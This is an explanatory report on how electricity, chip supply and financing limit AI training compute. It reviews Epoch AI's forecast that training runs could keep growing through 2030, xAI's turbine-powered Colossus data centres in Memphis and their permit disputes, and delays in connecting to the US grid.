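# Electricity and chips as limits on AI progress, and what a power breakthrough would tell forecasters

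## How electricity and chips turn into AI capability

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents are very large mathematical models that run on specialised chips, which need electricity. "Compute" means the amount of calculation an AI developer has available or uses, and it strongly affects what the developer's models can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes progress at the frontier to compute, better algorithms and data, and reports that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Growth at that pace requires chip factories and power plants, and either can fall short, depending on the place and year.

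### From the power plant to the chip

A data centre draws electricity from the public grid, its own generators, or both. Some of it goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computing hardware. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.4 needs 1.4 gigawatts (GW) to run 1 GW of hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* uses a default PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. These defaults are for full load, and the yearly average tends to be a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

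The AI chips use only part of the electricity that reaches the hardware, because servers also contain ordinary processors and network links, and further switches connect the servers to each other. Using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI estimates that a site with a PUE of 1.4 needs 2.44 watts for every watt its AI chips draw, so about 41% of the site's electricity reaches the chips.

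AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but low-precision, by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. Its figures imply that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site it tracks, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt (MW) of IT power, while New Carlisle, where Amazon runs its own Trainium chips, has about 790. The ratio depends on the make and generation of chip, and it rises as newer chips do more work per watt.

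### What developers do with compute

Training creates a model. The model predicts something about an example, such as the next word of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this across billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each example requires arithmetic with a large share of the parameters, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Researchers measure the total in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, increasingly by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers.

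Most of the computation used to develop a model happens outside the final training run. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. They found that the share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

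Inference is the use of a finished model. Each word of an answer requires another pass through the network, and "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which multiplies the computation needed. The extra computation improves results. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that an AI agent can use it for one long attempt, exploring and fixing mistakes along the way, or for several shorter attempts in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. A new power supply may therefore go toward serving more customers rather than training a larger model.

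### One gigawatt, converted into FLOP

Suppose a developer has 1 GW of IT power and fills it with current Nvidia chips. At a round 1,200 H100-equivalents per MW, that makes 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Take 10^15 operations a second for each, let the training software keep them working at 40% of that peak, and run them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

1.2 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

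Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much.

The answer could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The 10^15 figure is close to the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use the 8-bit format, which would about double the result. The 40% is on the optimistic side. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% in pre-training for the two Chinese companies, whose chips have slower memory and connections, and at 25% the total falls to 2.6 × 10^27. The run could also last longer than a hundred days. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and it sees economic reasons for developers to stop at around nine months. A nine-month run would multiply the result by 2.7. The most generous assumption is that the whole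 site is used for a single run, with no chips set aside for serving customers or running experiments.

### The scarcer input sets the total

Chips without power do nothing, and neither does power without chips. To a first approximation a data centre needs the two in a fixed proportion, and its compute is the smaller of the amounts that each allows:

compute in H100-equivalents = min(chips installed, 1,200 × IT power in MW)

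The binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits total output. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents of chips and 750 MW of IT power. That is enough power to run 900,000 of them, so power is the binding constraint and a tenth of the chips stand idle. If the developer immediately received another 5 GW for free, compute would rise by only 11%, to 1 million H100-equivalents, because chips would become the binding constraint. If the developer had started with 1,000 MW, the extra electricity would have added no compute.

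In practice, operators can replace old chips with ones that do more per watt, or run chips below full power. They also have a little unused capacity, since Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. But these adjustments are small compared with an extra 5 GW, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

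### How much capability extra compute buys

The 11% gain in the example would add very little capability, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute produces about the same improvement, whatever the starting point.

The clearest measurement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 stands at 2.09 and the stronger GPT-5 at 2.65. They then looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family the developer had used the same methods and data at different sizes, which isolates the effect of compute, and the authors fitted a straight line:

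C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The slope k averaged 0.168, so tenfold compute adds 0.39 units and 10% more compute adds 0.016. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the tenfold increase equals about eight months of ordinary progress and the 10% increase about eleven days.

The slope is uncertain because each family has only four models. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase in compute could equal anywhere from six to ten months of frontier progress. The frontier also sped up during 2024, so the same increase equals fewer months at the recent pace. The logarithmic pattern also appears beyond the Llama models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about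 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP.

Newer models did better than older ones with the same compute. This is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute, and it appears in the equation as a rise in b. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rise in b added about 0.3 units a year, equivalent to a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. By the same equation, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds about 0.27 units, so the two sources contributed roughly equally. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

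The gains from better algorithms also depend partly on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current models, with an older kind of network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. On this account, a developer whose compute stopped growing would also lose some algorithmic progress. But the experiments were tiny by industrial standards, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from them across about five orders of magnitude.

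### A higher level or faster growth

A one-time doubling of training compute adds 0.12 units of capability, about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The developer then keeps that lead over where it would have been, but improves at the old rate. If training compute instead goes from growing fivefold a year to growing tenfold a year, and continues at that pace, the developer gains an extra 0.12 units every year, and after five years its lead exceeds a year of progress. A single new power source, however large, produces only the one-time gain, because sustaining the faster growth requires an electricity supply that keeps growing faster than before and enough chips to match it.

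These sums leave out the effect of compute on research, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and further improvements get harder to find, so steady algorithmic progress requires steadily growing compute. They measure capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute for research and development, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028, their model projects month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. In the same model, a one-time jump in compute speeds up algorithmic progress only temporarily,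 because the easier ideas run out.

The model does not include research labour, so it is built on the assumption that more or better researchers, human or artificial, cannot improve algorithms any faster without more compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace with no added hardware, and the result is therefore not evidence against one.

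### Takeoff, and two questions about power

An explosion of that kind is one route to a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people mainly disagree about how long it will last. Writers set the endpoints differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could readily automate 100%.

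A breakthrough in power supply, such as a cheap fusion reactor, could speed up AI progress. The effect would depend on whether power is the limiting factor when the electricity reaches the data centres, how many unpowered chips are ready to use it, and whether the supply keeps growing afterwards.

Whether a power breakthrough is a sign of faster AI progress depends more on how it came about than on how many gigawatts it adds. If AI systems did most of the work of designing a new reactor, forecasters would learn a good deal about how well AI can do research, even if the first plant took ten years to build and never powered a data centre. If a government relaxed its permit rules and developers installed thousands of ordinary gas turbines, compute might well rise, but forecasters would learn almost nothing about what AI can do.

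## The forecast that training could keep growing until 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of how large a training run could get before developers ran short of something they needed. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the record was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would bring it to roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 had used about ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, but did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for it.

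The forecast estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030, then takes the smallest. The ranges below are 80% intervals. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites linked together | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
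| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | (delays within the computation) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### How the study estimated power

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need roughly 6 GW of power. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that required about 27 MW, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But the paper projects that chips will be four times as efficient by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic will double efficiency again, and that runs will last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run.

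The forecast also includes an estimate of how much power one developer could get. American data centres of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary data centres would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for a single training run, or about 8 GW. Because the growth rates are uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

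No single campus was likely to have 8 GW, so the developer would have to spread the run over several. This is possible because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch, the group of examples that the chips process before each update to the model. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre. According to the forecast, fibre-optic links could carry enough traffic for runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

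The price of electricity hardly affected the forecast. An H100 cost about $30,000, while building enough gas-fired capacity to power it and running that capacity for nine months would cost at most $6,000. Power was expected to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which a company that could afford the chips could still afford. The harder problem was the time needed to add supply. New transmission lines took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years in the interconnection queue, in which plants and large customers wait for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. The forecast therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were predicting, although a determined developer might add power faster.

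On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the linked-site range is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size of the run in question. On those numbers alone, the odds of having enough power were about even. The forecast's higher odds make sense only if developers could build faster than the utilities expected.

### Chips, data and latency

Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, so a shortage of the processors themselves seemed unlikely. The forecast focused instead on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Based on recent growth and company plans, it projected that output of both would rise by 30% to 100% a year, and it applied that range to AI chips. It added 44% a year for improvements in each chip's speed, then subtracted the chips that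 rival companies would own and those that would be used to serve customers. The middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Their estimate for data relies on the Chinchilla rule, an experimental finding that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a dataset of D tokens can support a run of:

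6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of what the forecast requires. Images and video could roughly triple the supply, but nobody knows how many tokens of text a second of video is worth. Training compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a range of more than a thousandfold in FLOP. These estimates leave out synthetic data, meaning examples that AI models generate. According to the forecast, synthetic data might remove the limit altogether but would roughly double the compute needed for a run.

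Latency limits training because part of the work has to happen in order. Each layer of a model needs the output of the one before, and the chips must finish one batch before they can usefully begin the next. Each layer takes at least about a ten-thousandth of a second per batch on current hardware. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. A nine-month run can therefore fit only a limited number of steps, however many chips the developer owns. This limit was at least fifteen times higher than the forecast.

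In the forecast, power was the tightest limit and chips the second tightest, but power was the easier of the two to expand. The United States had added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and many companies can build power stations, whereas new chip factories need scarce equipment and highly specialised workers.

### Later estimates of the same run

The 6 GW figure depends heavily on longer training runs. Epoch AI later estimated that longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites signs that frontier runs had settled at around two months because developers want to adopt new methods quickly. If runs stay at the Llama run's 72 days, the threefold saving in power disappears and the forecast requires about 17 GW.

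*Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a similar range, estimating that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, while the efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year and the length of runs grows by only 10% to 20% a year. The 4 to 16 GW range is an estimate of demand if the trend continues. The paper does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, so its estimate adds no support to the claim that the trend can continue.

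*AI in 2030* extends the trend to about 10^29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, and treats investment as the largest uncertainty. It also notes that the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year while the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold. Both trends could continue for a while because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. At those rates, though, a frontier run's share would roughly double every year and reach 26% in about three and a half years, which was the 2024 study's central value for a single run's share.

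The International AI Safety Report 2026 was less committal. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly slow by 2030, perhaps because of shortages of data or energy, but it could also plausibly continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply.

### Longer waits between decision and result

A developer with enough of every resource may still grow more slowly, because larger projects take longer. Lead time is the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. In an essay written after the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that lead time increases by about a year with each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute. A company that needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing can rent it almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a data centre costing several billion takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would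 need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Each wait is longer than the last. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have brought it to $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer waits, the essay put that date at around 2035. It acknowledged that the extra delay per tenfold increase could be as short as four months, and that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

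The argument is about a laboratory's total compute. By the paper's estimate, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that compute.

Events in 2026 have not followed the essay's path so far. Growth in OpenAI's spending rose instead of falling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. One reason is that a laboratory can skip the lead time by taking over someone else's existing capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of other capacity to bid for. Once they have taken over most of it, they will have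 to wait for new construction, and the essay's argument will apply more strongly.

### Whether money runs out first

The same Epoch AI newsletter contains the best argument that financing will become the binding constraint. Once the leading labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share of existing compute, quadrupling each year will require the whole industry to more than double its annual spending every year, even with better chips. Spending could be about $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of world economic output. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030. The author thinks that could happen only if AI itself were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

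Some commentators expected the limit sooner. The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, reported in summer 2026 that the business publication Stratechery thought capital might be the next binding constraint, ahead of compute or power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' AI investment that year at nearly $700 billion and noted that this still did not buy enough compute to meet demand.

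Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. It examines how Anthropic financed the $50 billion expansion it announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and another $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Special-purpose companies, rather than Anthropic, borrow the money, buy the equipment or put up the buildings, and repay the lenders with income from long-term leases.

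Much of the lending took place before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which counts against the lead-time essay's assumption that investors wait to see returns. But Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Lenders provided only $4.5 billion of the chip debt without such a promise, and they charged 8.5% interest on it, against 5.75% on most of the rest. The rate was higher partly because these lenders are also last in line for repayment. The case shows that a fast-growing laboratory can borrow on this scale when a richer supplier shares the risk, but not how many such promises suppliers can make.

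Rising revenue has since made borrowing easier. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. AI shares then fell in autumn 2026, after both of these articles had appeared. This does not cancel signed loans, and Anthropic's lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion for chips in stages by summer 2027. But it makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and it could make suppliers more reluctant to guarantee other companies' debts. Any effect on construction would probably appear in 2028 or later, so the 2026 figures cannot show whether there will be one.

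### The forecast against the figures for 2026

Epoch AI also produced nearly all the data available for checking its forecast. But it publishes the measurements separately, and they can be used to test the forecast in several ways.

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the 2024 study assumed. The study assumed that the number of chips made would grow 30% to 100% a year and the speed of each chip 44% a year, which means the computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, and there are faint signs of a further slowdown, though these may reflect only the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

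According to the forecast, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to gather enough for the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. But total sales don't establish whether any one company could or would devote a fifth of that compute to a single model.

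The estimate of 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030 now looks too low. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic alone will have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, although not necessarily all in the United States. *Scaling Intelligence* already treated more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030 as plausible. These forecasts and plans are weaker evidence than chips already bought.

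The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and puts the trend at 3.3-fold a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 after allowing for errors in the data. The record for power capacity has grown more slowly because newer chips do more per watt. It has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

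A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million, and Epoch AI's researchers do not expect any site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. They expect Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site then continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, it will reach 16 million in spring 2029. At 2.3-fold a year, it will reach 16 million that autumn. Either date leaves time for a six-month run to finish in 2030.

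The calculation assumes that Hyperion opens on schedule, and large data centres are more often late than early. It also assumes that one training run uses a whole site, and leaves out runs that link several smaller sites. Because a big site takes years to build, its opening is better evidence of what investors believed when they approved it than of how fast AI is improving now.

Laboratories' spending on compute has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute, since the rental price of AI chips rose about 30% during 2026. The spending also covers inference and experiments, so it is only a loose guide to the size of final training runs.

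These laboratories' compute is growing faster than the supply of chips, which can continue only while their share of the world's compute can still rise. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two together have 20% of the total, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80% within five years. The world's compute is now growing nearer 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 80% in about three years.

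The study forecast the size of the largest training run, which none of this measures. The most recent public figure is the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. That is about three times the study's trend line for 2025, which is about 1.6 × 10^26. The line reaches 6.4 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. No run of that size is known, but the leading companies disclose too little for outsiders to rule one out.

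Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would take 400 times the training compute of Grok 4, or growth of 3.3-fold a year from 2025. That is slower than the historical trend, about the same as the growth of the largest site, and faster than the growth in chip sales. If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the largest run in 2030 would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a quarter of the forecast. By the slope that Ho and colleagues measured, a fourfold shortfall in training compute sets the frontier back about five months, before counting any further delay from research that developers could not do for lack of chips.

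## Memphis: getting round a slow electricity grid

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI treated power as the tightest limit on training runs, but said a determined developer might add it faster than utilities expected. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, was already doing so in Memphis, Tennessee. It has built two large data centres there, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and got both running on gas turbines that arrived on trailers.

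### How xAI powered the two sites

For Colossus 1, xAI took over a former appliance factory in 2024. The utilities' timetables suggested that it would take years to get enough grid power for the first chips. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, xAI instead brought in mobile gas generators and had the first chips running in September 2024, about four months after the generators began to arrive. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, published by Works in Progress, reports that the site could at first draw only 8 MW from the grid, and that xAI installed 422 MW of turbines to make up the difference.

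The turbines were a stopgap until the site could get power from the grid. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 MW, and Cleanview believes the figure is now 300 MW, based on satellite images of a second substation. Aerial photographs once showed 35 turbines at the site, and 12 remain.

xAI also needed batteries, because the chips in a training run speed up and slow down together. At Colossus 1 demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, as Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report, and such swings wear out turbine shafts. On a large grid, the spinning mass of many power plants resists sudden changes. An isolated site has to supply that steadiness itself, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

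In May 2026, Colossus 2 still had no grid supply and ran entirely on behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated at or beside a data centre for its own use. The data centre is a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven. An xAI affiliate bought the plant's site, an old power station, in July 2025. Because the plant is in Mississippi, that state was responsible for the air permit, rather than the Tennessee county that had permitted turbines at Colossus 1.

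Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company filings.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | land clearing begins | 0 | |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
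| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

The site went from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt in 16 months, while Epoch AI considers about two years normal. The turbines arrived at about the same rate as the chips. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, the 946 MW of IT power in June would need almost exactly that much. The project used ordinary turbines under permissive rules and required no new technology or advance in AI.

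### The permit and air-quality disputes

Colossus 1 drew complaints from the start. In a letter to Musk, the congressman Frank Pallone (2026) writes that the site had at least 16 turbines and no air permits by 12 June 2024. He adds that the turbines' potential emissions made the site the third-largest source of pollution in Shelby County, ahead of a refinery and a power plant.

The fight over Southaven is larger. Under federal rules, a gas plant of this kind that could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant a year must go through a full review, which can add years to a project. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt from permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that 27 of the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides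 a year, nearly seven times the threshold. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, which sets out the plaintiffs' case, the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

xAI kept adding turbines during the lawsuit. By July the state's regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The alleged emissions also rose, to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

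The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the Southaven lawsuit, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, argued that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy and that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs, as Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* reports. xAI told SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, that its turbines have advanced emission controls and that monitoring shows local air meeting federal standards, but whether the plant needed a permit is a separate question.

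In July 2026 xAI announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. A permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, which the state approved in March, will replace them. On 30 October, federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI it was exempt, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

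These penalties are small compared with the income at stake. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two sites, while a year of fines for a single violation would total $45 million. The more serious risk is a shutdown, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents without power. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX listed injunctions and revoked permits as threats to its AI business in its stock market filing. In the same filing, SpaceX disclosed plans to buy another $2.8 billion of turbines, which equals about ten weeks of Anthropic's rent.

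### Why the American grid is slow

A new power plant changes the flow of electricity through the lines around it, so the grid operator's engineers first simulate the grid at peak demand with the plant added. They find any equipment that would overload and estimate the cost of upgrading it. If the developer accepts the cost, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for it. The parties sign an agreement only after these steps, and the utility then starts building. Large customers such as data centres go through a separate but similar queue.

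The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Works in Progress blames the first-come, first-served rule. Applying costs little, so developers file speculative requests, or several for the same project, and they have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect in Texas, where the grid's record demand is 85.9 GW.

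Clearing the queue would not be enough, because the equipment is also scarce. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) found that the wait for a gas turbine had grown from a historical norm of about 18 months to three or four years. The wait for the transformers that connect a power plant to the grid had grown just as long. A gas plant that once took two years to develop now takes at least four. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has about 57 GW of projects that have finished their studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. But since 2020 developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, mostly because of permits, supply delays or financing.

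Utilities also miss the dates they promise data centres, for similar reasons. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that offer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty. Regulators have started to respond, and in June 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a track in PJM that cuts the study of selected power plants to about ten months, but developers still have to wait for turbines.

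### Energy, peak capacity and connections

According to Works in Progress, the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't deliver it to them. Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year. In 2024, 42% of the Texas grid's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that switched to batteries or its own generators during the peaks could use much of this spare capacity without new power plants. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that such flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to keep it rare in the near term.

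*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the grid also lacks the peak capacity to supply data centres that want full power at every hour. It notes that the country's power plants have gained 172 GW of rated capacity since 2010. But grid planners count only what a plant is likely to deliver when demand is highest, which under PJM's rules is 84% of a coal plant's capacity and 13% of a solar farm's. By this measure, American capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen, because solar and wind replaced coal.

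PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured only enough capacity for a reserve of 14.4% above peak demand, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target. Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the whole country to run out by 2027. They estimate that about 15 GW of reliable capacity is added each year, while new data centres would need 21 GW in 2026 alone.

So the country has enough energy over the year, but too little reliable capacity at peak demand and too few grid connections. A cheaper source of energy would not shorten the connection queue, because a new plant would have to join it unless it was built beside the data centre.

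### Evidence that chips have waited for power

The best-known evidence is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on a podcast in late 2025. He said that Microsoft might have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this, rather than chip supply, was its problem at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* gives the remark in full. Microsoft was short of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and everything else in place for the chips, so the shortage was partly one of finished buildings. Nadella gave no figure for the idle chips, so the remark shows that power can limit a large company but not how much compute was lost.

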